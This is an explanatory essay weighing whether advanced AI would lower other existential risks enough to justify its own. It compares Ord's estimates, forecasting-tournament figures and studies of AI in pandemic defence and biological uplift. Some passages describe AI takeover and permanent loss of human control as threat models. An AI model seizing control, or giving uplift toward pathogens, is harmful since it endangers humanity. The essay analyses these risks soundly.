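# Does building advanced AI reduce the other existential risks facing future people, and would that justify the risk it adds?

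## What is the argument that AI would make future people safer?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The term includes superintelligence, which would far outperform the best human minds in practically every field. Some researchers think advanced AI could end human history or ruin it for good, and some of them think it could also protect humanity from pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers of that scale. This possible protection is the basis of an argument for building it despite the danger. If advanced AI would remove more risk than it adds, building it would make future people safer. Whether it would do so is a question about probabilities, separate from the ethical question of whether the added safety would excuse the builders.

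In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord used the term "existential risk" for risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its prospects, and existential risk is the chance of one. A teenager who drives home drunk runs a similar risk, because he may die or survive with an injury that prevents him from doing nearly everything he could have done.

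Defenders of the argument start by arguing that humanity has no safe option. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories" and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Without superintelligence, people would keep dying of disease and old age, and humanity would still face existential risks that he expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Building it would add unprecedented risks from AI itself, but could remove or greatly reduce the existing ones.

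Bostrom is surely right that nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens would still exist if people declined to build AI. But this does not show that building AI is less dangerous than declining to, and there may be other options. People could build superintelligence later, after more work on safety, and much of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait. They could also use narrow AI, which is built for one limited task such as spotting outbreaks, and get part of the protection with less of the danger.

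### The argument in four premises

Background risk is the existential risk that humanity would face if no one built advanced AI. With that term in hand, the argument runs:

1. Background risk is substantial. (Empirical)
2. Successful AI, meaning advanced AI that works as people hope, would cut background risk. (Empirical)
3. The cut is larger than the risk that AI adds. (Empirical)
4. An act that lowers people's total risk does not wrong them. (Ethical)

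Therefore, people who build advanced AI do not wrong future people, even though they expose them to a new danger.

An invented example shows how the empirical premises fit together. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% chance of existential catastrophe this century without advanced AI. Suppose that successful AI would bring this down to 5%, but that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Humanity then gets through the century only if AI goes well and nothing else goes wrong, and the chance of that is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Total risk falls from 20% to 14.5%. More generally, let *b* be the background risk, *a* the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and *r* the risk that remains if AI succeeds. Building AI lowers total risk when

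1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < *b*.

With *b* at 20% and *r* at 5%, this holds if *a* is below about 16%. So the argument can fail because AI is too dangerous, even if background risk is large and AI would greatly reduce it.

The argument could also fail even if its arithmetic is correct. Of the 14.5 points of risk that remain in the example, 10 come from AI. A person who dies in an AI catastrophe dies because of what the builders did, and we can't tell whether she has a complaint against them by measuring risk.

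### Risks that build up and risks that come at once

The example treats the risk over a century as a single chance event, but real risks arise over time. A hazard rate is the chance of existential catastrophe in a given year if humanity has survived until then. Even a low rate adds up. *What is existential security?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good), quotes Ord's calculation that at a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, which is only 5% of the time it has already survived.

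State risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A family in a house with bad wiring faces a state risk, because a fire is more likely over ten years than over one. Transition risk is the one-off risk of moving into a new condition, like the family's risk of an electric shock on the day they rewire the house. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calls the second kind "step risk" and Ord calls it "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes. Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk, while deploying the first superintelligence would be a transition risk, at least if the danger passed once the system was running safely.

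Delaying AI can therefore either lower or raise total existential risk, which McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, defines as the cumulative probability of an existential catastrophe over time. He reasons that delay gives researchers longer to make superintelligence safe, but state risks keep accumulating and other dangerous technologies may arrive. Delay tends to lower the total if AI risk is high relative to the other risks combined, and to raise it if AI risk is relatively low.

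McAleese also expects total risk to jump when superintelligence arrives and then probably stop rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the AI can prevent all others. The second possibility depends on his definition of an aligned superintelligence (one whose goals fit human interests) as safe in itself and powerful enough to eliminate every further risk. But defining it this way doesn't show that anyone could build such a system, or that a less perfect one would protect people so completely.

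According to the EA Forum entry, human activity causes much more existential risk than nature does, which suggests that most of the risk comes from transitions rather than from the mere passing of time. If so, the main danger in a world without AI is what else people might invent in the meantime. Anyone who calls background risk substantial then has to explain which inventions those are and why people could hold back AI but not these inventions.

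### From 2003 to 2026

An early version of the argument centred on the risks of another invention, advanced nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, assumed that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably develop it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks in any case. If superintelligence comes before advanced nanotechnology, it may help humanity avoid the use of nanotechnology in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive it and then face superintelligence as well. Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise overall risk seemed to be to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

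This argument is easier to defend than the one with four premises. The risk from AI cancels out because it is present whether AI arrives before or after the other technologies, so the conclusion would hold even if AI were the most dangerous technology of all. But the risk cancels out only if superintelligence is assumed to be inevitable. Someone who drops that assumption and asks whether anyone should build superintelligence at all has to show that AI removes more risk than it adds.

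In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expanded the list of dangers that AI might remove. The list now included asteroids, natural pandemics and technological accidents, as well as wars and arms races if a single system came to coordinate the world. He also pointed out that the argument for building AI quickly assumes that AI is equally risky whenever it arrives. He saw strong reasons to think that the risk would fall over several decades, mainly because researchers would have more time to learn how to control such systems, and this favours waiting.

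Ord, who has advised the AI company DeepMind, took up the idea in his 2020 book, which is excerpted in the forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. He calls protection from other existential risks one key way in which AI could improve humanity's long-term future. He concludes that the danger from AI is a reason for "proceeding with due caution", not for abandoning the technology. He gives the idea one paragraph, after several pages on how an AI system might seize control of the world, and does not say there how much protection he expects.

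Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that nations should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the book's website, they accept that nuclear war and bioterrorism are also real threats. They consider superintelligence uniquely pressing, partly because investors are putting tens of billions of dollars into AI but not into creating superviruses. They also compare AI to an imaginary reactor fuel that grows more profitable the more companies enrich it, until at some unknown level it ignites the atmosphere.

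Bostrom wrote in 2026 that sufficiently advanced AI "could remove or reduce many other risks to our survival". Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that. Bostrom observes in a footnote that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay. They dispute the size of *a* in the inequality above, because they regard catastrophe as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present knowledge. When *a* is close to 1, the argument could hold only if the background risk were also close to 1. Someone who puts *a* at a few per cent can accept everything else they say about nuclear war and bioterrorism and still reach the opposite conclusion.

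### Safety, wealth and longer lives

Defenders of advanced AI often list several benefits together, only some of which concern existential risk. Bostrom hopes for cures for all diseases and treatments that restore youthful health to the old. Separately, he hopes that superintelligence could help governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Ord also treats a brighter future as a separate benefit from protection from existential risk.

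The distinction matters because the benefits go to different people. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies. Medicine that prevented those deaths would be an enormous good for people now alive. But humanity has continued through all such deaths so far, and curing ageing this century would not make a person born three centuries from now more likely to inherit a working civilisation. Greater wealth would not necessarily make future people safer either, because a richer world might spend more on guarding against pandemics or more on developing dangerous technologies. Bostrom's 2026 models count only the interests of existing people, so even a strong result from them would not show that future people would be safer.

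### Extinction, and catastrophes that leave victims

The meaning of "safer" also depends on which catastrophe is avoided, because existential catastrophes differ in what they do to future people. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described two that fall short of extinction. One is a collapse that ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. The other is "a world in chains", in which a global totalitarian regime keeps people in extremely constrained lives with no way out.

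*The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces a chapter in which Ord writes that an AI takeover could easily be an existential catastrophe even without extinction, because humanity would have permanently given up control over its future. The outcome would depend on how a small number of people had set up the system. It might be decent with luck, but it might just as easily be a dystopia that no later generation could undo.

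Extinction kills the people alive when it happens and prevents everyone after them from existing. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on particular people, people who never exist are not victims, and it is hard to say in what sense AI could make them safer. After a permanent loss of control, by contrast, generation after generation would still be born and could suffer from what the AI's builders did, even if many of those people would not have been born had history gone otherwise.

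The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe also matters for the claim that successful AI would reduce background risk. An AI system that ended war by ruling the world permanently would lower the chance of extinction, but by Ord's definition it might itself be an existential catastrophe. A single figure for total risk may not show that a lower risk of extinction came with a higher risk of permanent AI rule.

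### The ethical premise

Risk imposition means exposing other people to a danger they did not choose, as a driver does by speeding past a school. Ord writes that future people may be even more powerless against the risks that people now impose on them than the dispossessed of today are, and he told Fitch that people who are not yet born cannot vote.

The premise that an act does not wrong people if it lowers their total risk allows netting, which is judging an imposed risk only after subtracting the risks that the same project removes. For example, a factory owner nets when he pays for the town's new ambulance and then defends his toxic smoke by saying that residents are now less likely to die overall.

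Someone who judges acts only by their total results will see netting as the right way to count. Others will want to know more about the factory. Non-consequentialist views hold that an act with the best total results can still be wrong because of rights, consent, fairness or the way a harm comes about. Many people think this way about small matters. For example, they think reading a friend's diary can be wrong even if it does her more good than harm.

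Contractualism is a non-consequentialist view on which an act is wrong if any individual it affects could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. A tenant who cannot sleep could reject a principle that lets her neighbour play the drums at three in the morning, however many of his friends enjoy the music. In the case of AI, the principle would let builders create a new danger whenever doing so lowers total risk. A future person might accept it because it improves her own chances, or she might reject it on the ground that the builders could have reduced the old dangers without creating a new one.

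## How large are the risks being compared?

Whether AI would improve a future person's chances depends on how large the risk from AI is and how large the other risks are. An insurer can work out the risk of a house fire by counting past fires, but humanity has never had an existential catastrophe, so people have to rely on judgement to estimate the risk of one.

The best-known estimates are Ord's best guesses in *The Precipice*, which put the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 6. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

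Participants wrote down their forecasts and reasons, then discussed and revised them in teams. Since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, the organisers rewarded people for correctly guessing what other participants would forecast, according to an account of the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. The organisers asked about pathogens only in separate surveys, because their funders worried that open discussion could spread dangerous information.

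| Hazard | Ord (2020): existential catastrophe within 100 years | Ord's later revision | Tournament: extinction by 2100 | Tournament superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | Mixed | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | Mixed | Experts 1%, superforecasters 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | Mixed | Superforecasters 0.002% | 1% |
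| Nuclear war | 0.1% | Up | Experts 0.55%, superforecasters 0.074% | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | Down | – | – |
| Natural hazards such as asteroids | 0.01% | – | Superforecasters 0.004% | 0.05% |
| Other and unforeseen human-made dangers | About 5% | – | – | – |
| All causes | 16.7% | – | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% | 9% |

The tournament figures are medians, and "extinction" there includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

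Ord reviewed his estimates in a talk almost four years after the book came out. He didn't publish new numbers, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much. But he thought climate risk had fallen, since the world was no longer on the worst emissions path and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, with the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States due to expire. He saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. For example, scientists had developed Covid vaccines very quickly, but governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic.

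### Where the saving could come from

AI is the largest single risk on Ord's list, and the natural risks are tiny. Successful AI that protected humanity perfectly from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars would remove a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, of which asteroids make up only 1 in 1,000,000, as McAleese reports. That benefit could not justify a 10% risk from AI. Eliminating the risks from nuclear war and climate change as well would remove only another 1 in 1,000 each.

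So almost all of the reduction in risk would have to come from dangers that people create, mostly through technologies that don't exist yet. McAleese combines Ord's figures for engineered pandemics (1 in 30), unforeseen human-made risks (1 in 30) and other human-made risks (1 in 50) into a total of about 8%. More than half of that comes from the last two categories. The case for AI as a protector therefore depends heavily on dangers that nobody has yet described, and it's hard to say how well AI would protect people from them.

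Even if successful AI removed all of that 8%, it would remove slightly less risk than the 10% it adds, but the figures are far too rough for such a small difference to matter. They also don't quite measure what the argument needs, because Ord was forecasting a single future in which people might or might not build advanced AI. As McAleese notes, that forecast assumes people make a serious effort to keep AI safe. The chance of catastrophe from a system built without that effort could be much higher. McAleese guessed 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022, though he called this estimate very uncertain.

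The tournament's organisers came closer to the right question in a follow-up survey. They told participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. She gives no forecast conditional on such AI not arriving, so the background risk, which is half of the comparison, is missing.

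### How the event and the forecaster change the answer

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. By these estimates, there is a large risk from other sources for AI to reduce if the goal is to prevent mass death, but AI is itself the main threat if the goal is only to prevent extinction.

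Several teams in the tournament argued that killing almost everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would cause extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could permanently take control of the survivors, which Ord would also count as an existential catastrophe. This difference in definition may explain some of the gap between his 10% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the superforecasters gave only a 2.1% chance that AI would kill even a tenth of humanity.

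The superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction from the separate hazards in the table add up to about 0.47%, but their median forecast of extinction from any cause was 1%. Estimates of background risk therefore depend on the method used. Adding up the hazards other than AI gives 0.09%, less than a quarter of the AI risk. Subtracting the AI risk from the overall figure gives 0.62%, which is larger than the AI risk. Neither calculation is reliable, because medians needn't add up.

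A fair comparison also has to take both estimates from the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. An advocate of building AI could make it look like the smaller danger by pairing the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI with the experts' 1% for engineered pandemics, and an opponent could make it look much larger by pairing the experts' 3% for AI with the superforecasters' 0.01% for engineered pandemics.

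### Newer estimates of the risk from AI

Most later surveys have asked about AI alone. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. Its *FAQ* describes four versions of a question about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% on three versions and 10% on the other.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). AI Impacts responds to worries about bias by noting that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. This shows that few people quit partway through, but Dietterich never started, and we don't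 know how many others stayed away for the same reason.

Much higher estimates came from 59 people surveyed in February 2026 before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. A reader commenting on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* warned about selection effects, since people who study the everyday ethics of AI are unlikely to attend such a summit. People who think existential risk is negligible are also unlikely to attend, so the 25% mainly reflects the views of the people most worried about it.

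The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who make specific forecasts about AI every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026 it asked the panel and a group of superforecasters how likely AI was to cause, by the end of 2050, an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median forecast was 62% among the experts and 70% among the superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

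One plane crash could kill 50 people, so we can infer little about existential risk from these forecasts. But the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts here, whereas in the 2022 tournament they were much less pessimistic than the experts about extinction. Perhaps the two groups largely agree that AI will do serious harm but disagree about how much worse things could get.

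### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus that ends civilisation. A forecaster could count this as an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic, and a careless one could count it as both. Forecasters in the tournament had many chances to make this mistake. Hadshar quotes teams that included pathogens created by AI and nuclear wars triggered by AI among the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

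A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose humanity faces a 3% chance of an AI takeover, a 2% chance of a pandemic engineered with AI's help and a 4% chance of some other catastrophe, for a total of about 9%. Suppose also that someone assumes successful AI would remove all background risk, and decides whether to build it by comparing the risk from AI with the background risk.

| Where the forecaster puts the pandemic | AI risk | Background risk | Apparent result of building AI |
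|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI | 5% | 4% | Total risk rises |
| Under background risk | 3% | 6% | Total risk falls |
| Under both | 5% | 6% | Total risk falls |

The dangers are the same in every row. If the pandemic is listed under background risk, AI gets credit for removing a danger that may exist only because of AI. Listing it under both headings inflates the total to 11%.

Where the pandemic belongs depends on what would happen if nobody built advanced AI. It counts as background risk if the terrorists could have made the virus without any AI, or with only narrow biological software that would exist anyway. If they needed advanced AI, it counts as AI risk. Suppose half of the 2% would remain without advanced AI. The AI risk is then 4% and the background risk 5%, so building AI again appears to lower the total.

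Forecasters could avoid having to decide whether a particular virus counted as a biological risk or an AI risk by estimating the total risk in two futures, one with advanced AI and one without. They would still have to imagine a world where people had decided not to build advanced AI, and say what its governments and scientists would be doing instead.

### Are numbers like these worth using?

One criticism is that nobody has a track record of predicting existential catastrophes. Forecasters' record on shorter-term questions isn't entirely reassuring. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025.

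The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on existential risk. Being right about how quickly AI would learn mathematics therefore doesn't show that the people most worried about AI are right about whether it will kill us.

Another criticism is that the estimates disagree far too much. A commenter on the 2026 survey calculated that the middle 90% of tournament forecasts of extinction caused by AI ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after leaving out seven people. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other side's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their existing beliefs when they are unlikely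 to be proved wrong soon.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Extinction Tournament* observes that the two groups largely agreed where there was clear past data, as with global warming, and disagreed about things that had never happened. The argument for AI depends mostly on the second kind of case.

The wording of a question can also change the estimates greatly. In a separate survey of the public, people gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought this would affect experts less because most of them had already thought their views through. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an expert's estimate by a factor of a thousand.

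Vague definitions of the outcome are also a problem, because two people can agree about everything an AI system will do and still disagree about whether it will destroy humanity's potential. The tournament's question was whether the population would fall below 5,000, which is much clearer but leaves out a permanent dictatorship over eight billion people.

The usual reply is that a decision needs some estimate. A government that lets companies build advanced AI because nobody knows the risks is still treating the risk as acceptable, and one that bans it is assuming that waiting is safer. Karger and colleagues think that forecasting methods like theirs could inform such decisions, though they accept that even skilled forecasters have a limited ability to predict unprecedented events. McAleese adds that estimates can be useful even if only roughly right, because some existential risks are thousands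 of times larger than others.

He is right about asteroids. Even if Ord's figure for AI were a thousand times too high, AI would still be more dangerous than asteroids. But rough estimates are much less useful for comparing AI with all the other dangers that people might create, because Ord's figures are close, at 10% for AI and about 8% for the rest combined. If either figure is wrong by a third, the other dangers could be the larger risk.

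## Could AI lower the risk of pandemics?

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century, the largest specific risk he names apart from AI. Much of the protection AI might give future people would therefore have to come from preventing these pandemics or stopping them early.

To stop a pandemic, someone has to notice the new pathogen, researchers have to design and test a vaccine or drug, factories have to make it, and health workers have to get it to people. Speeding up one of these steps saves at most the time that step takes. If design takes a tenth of the time between the first case and the last injection, an AI system that designs vaccines instantly saves only that tenth.

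An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how slow some of these steps still were in 2026. The government declared the outbreak, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, on 15 May. The virus had no approved vaccine, and by 29 November the authorities had counted 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

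### Noticing an outbreak

In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI proposes using AI to look for unusual patterns in medical data and metagenomic sequencing data. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a microbe that nobody was testing for. AI could search both kinds of data much faster than people can.

But AI can't analyse a blood sample until someone has reached the patient and taken it. The World Health Organization reports in *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) that 335 of the 512 deaths recorded in the two weeks to 3 November happened outside treatment centres. New cases kept appearing among people health workers weren't monitoring, and violence made the region hard to work in, as AP's *First vaccine designed to protect against a rare virus that causes Ebola* (2026) describes.

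### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can buy made-to-order DNA from companies, many of which check whether an order resembles part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Edward You, who represented the FBI in the group that wrote the US government's 2010 screening guidance, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that the group did much less to assess customers' intentions than to identify dangerous sequences.

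AI has since made dangerous sequences harder to identify. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI software to redesign proteins of concern and found that screening tools couldn't reliably detect the new versions. They then patched the tools. In a second test, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. Nobody knows how well the redesigned proteins would work, since they were only computer predictions.

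This is one of the few measured defensive gains of 2025 and 2026. But the researchers were repairing a weakness that AI had created, so the 97% figure isn't evidence that people are safer than they were before the design software existed.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy under which anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy DNA from suppliers that screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories or individuals, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Gammack, who works for a DNA supplier, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening for these customers is still "largely an honor system".

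About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so even a law covering every American supplier would leave a gap. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks foreign suppliers might adopt screening anyway to keep access to the American market. Even universal screening would not stop viruses from jumping from bats to people.

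### Designing and testing vaccines

Researchers at the University of Cambridge used AI to find features that a family of coronaviruses shares, and built a vaccine around them. The immunologist Neil Mabbott describes the first human trial in *World's first AI‑designed vaccine explained* (2026), published by the vaccine alliance Gavi. The vaccine was safe and produced antibodies that recognised several of the viruses. But the immune responses were modest, and larger trials are still needed to show whether it prevents infection.

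Vaccine design wasn't the main cause of delay in the Ebola outbreak. By late August, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, was supporting five vaccines made for the Bundibugyo virus (CEPI, *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials*, 2026). The first efficacy test of any of them began on 30 November, 199 days after the government declared the outbreak. Researchers then had to vaccinate people at risk and wait to see how many fell ill.

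CEPI wants to have a safe and effective vaccine in as little as 100 days. Modellers estimate that having vaccines that quickly would have saved more than 8 million lives in the COVID pandemic, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*. AI could help by forecasting where an outbreak will spread, so that researchers can run trials where there will be enough cases. Researchers also need trained staff on site before the outbreak starts, and CEPI is paying to keep such staff at African trial sites, as it explains in allAfrica's *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026).

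### Manufacture, delivery and clean air

AI might help engineers run vaccine factories more efficiently, but someone still has to pay for the factories. Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026) reports that the US government cancelled more than $700 million of funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine in 2025, and that CEPI replaced $54.3 million of it. The article also reports that CEPI's head, Richard Hatchett, worries that distrust of vaccines will lead people to refuse them in a future pandemic. Gavi warns that there is still no predictable source of money for delivering vaccines and drugs on the scale an engineered pandemic would require.

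Better vaccine designs can make delivery easier. The Cambridge vaccine uses DNA, which is generally easier to store than the mRNA in many COVID vaccines, and health workers can give it without needles. Delivering it still requires roads, staff and people willing to take it.

Respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter the air) and clean-air systems in buildings avoid many of these delays because they can block unidentified pathogens. OpenAI hopes that AI will speed up the development of both, but reports no results yet. Here too the slow part is physical, because someone has to make and store enough respirators and install the air systems before the pandemic begins.

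### Could AI help someone start a pandemic?

The best experimental evidence comes from a randomised trial of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

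Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it, so chance could easily explain the difference. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. In a further analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

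The trial is good evidence that an AI model can do well on written biology tests without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence that AI is safe. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers tested models that are now more than a year old, and they warn against treating the result as a worst case. They also studied only beginners, and a trained biologist would be better at spotting a model's mistakes. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

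Robots could also reduce the need for practical skill. NTI reports that automated laboratories are making experiments possible without years of hands-on training.

AI developers take the danger seriously. OpenAI writes that its evaluations show advanced models "can meaningfully assist biology workflows", and that it wants defenders to have strong tools before less responsible people can use similar ones for harm. Such assistance could help a cancer researcher or a terrorist, so this finding doesn't measure how much the danger has grown. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the US government to make DNA screening compulsory. They warned that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

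### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked two groups about the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, deliberate or accidental. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters about an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people about the trial of beginners and about the chance of an outbreak that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage.

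| Survey | What forecasters assumed or knew | Median forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, experts | No special assumption | 0.3% |
| First survey, experts | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| First survey, experts | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| First survey, experts | The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |
| Second survey | Before hearing the trial's results | 0.3% |
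| Second survey | After hearing them | 0.2% |
| Second survey | A later trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

Most participants in the first survey thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast would now imply a yearly risk of 1.5%. Yet the median forecast in the second survey, which began after o3's result, was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, which weakens the comparison, but it suggests that passing the test mattered less than the experts had assumed.

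How much AI raises the risk of biological attacks also depends on why they are so rare. Participants in a workshop held by CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, saw no good explanation for their near-total absence, since the technical barriers seem low. AI could make attacks much more likely if would-be attackers mostly lack skill, but better instructions will make less difference if few people want to use such weapons. Even then, one additional attacker could matter if the weapon were deadly enough.

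### Danger first, protection later

Even if advanced AI would eventually protect everyone from pandemics, it could raise the risk first, because it might help attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker needs only one pathogen to succeed, while defenders have to protect billions of people and wait for clinical trials, manufacturing and government action.

A model that refuses every dangerous request wouldn't entirely solve this problem. If AI speeds up biology in general, people will learn things that make deadlier pathogens possible, and some of them could use that knowledge without further help from AI. Scientists probably couldn't learn much more about how viruses spread without also learning how to make one spread better.

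Whether AI lowers the risk of pandemics depends heavily on how long defences take to catch up with the dangers it adds. Suppose that without AI an engineered pandemic has a 0.03% chance of ending humanity each year, or about 3% over a century, which is close to Ord's figure. Suppose also that AI multiplies the yearly risk by five until defences catch up, and then cuts it to a tenth of its original level. The total risk over the century is then about 1.8% if defences take ten years to catch up, and about 4% if they take 25. AI lowers the total risk only if they catch up within about 18 years. These numbers are invented, apart from the factor of five, which matches the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the experts' forecasts of much smaller epidemics.

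Even if people would eventually make the same discoveries without AI, making them faster could add to the danger by leaving less time to respond to each one. The White House issued its DNA screening policy 15 months after its own deadline. If AI compressed a century of biology into a decade, the same delay would cover more than twelve years' worth of discoveries at the old pace.

### Can defenders stay ahead?

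One way to keep AI from helping attackers is to restrict access. OpenAI plans to give approved institutions its stronger biological tools, monitor their use and withdraw access if necessary. The experts' forecasts suggest that restrictions could help a lot, since safeguards lowered their estimate of the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. But the lower estimate assumed that leading models stayed under their developers' control and had protections against misuse, and that major economies required DNA screening by law. The new American policy falls well short of that. One careless developer could also undo much of the benefit by releasing a capable model for anyone to download and modify.

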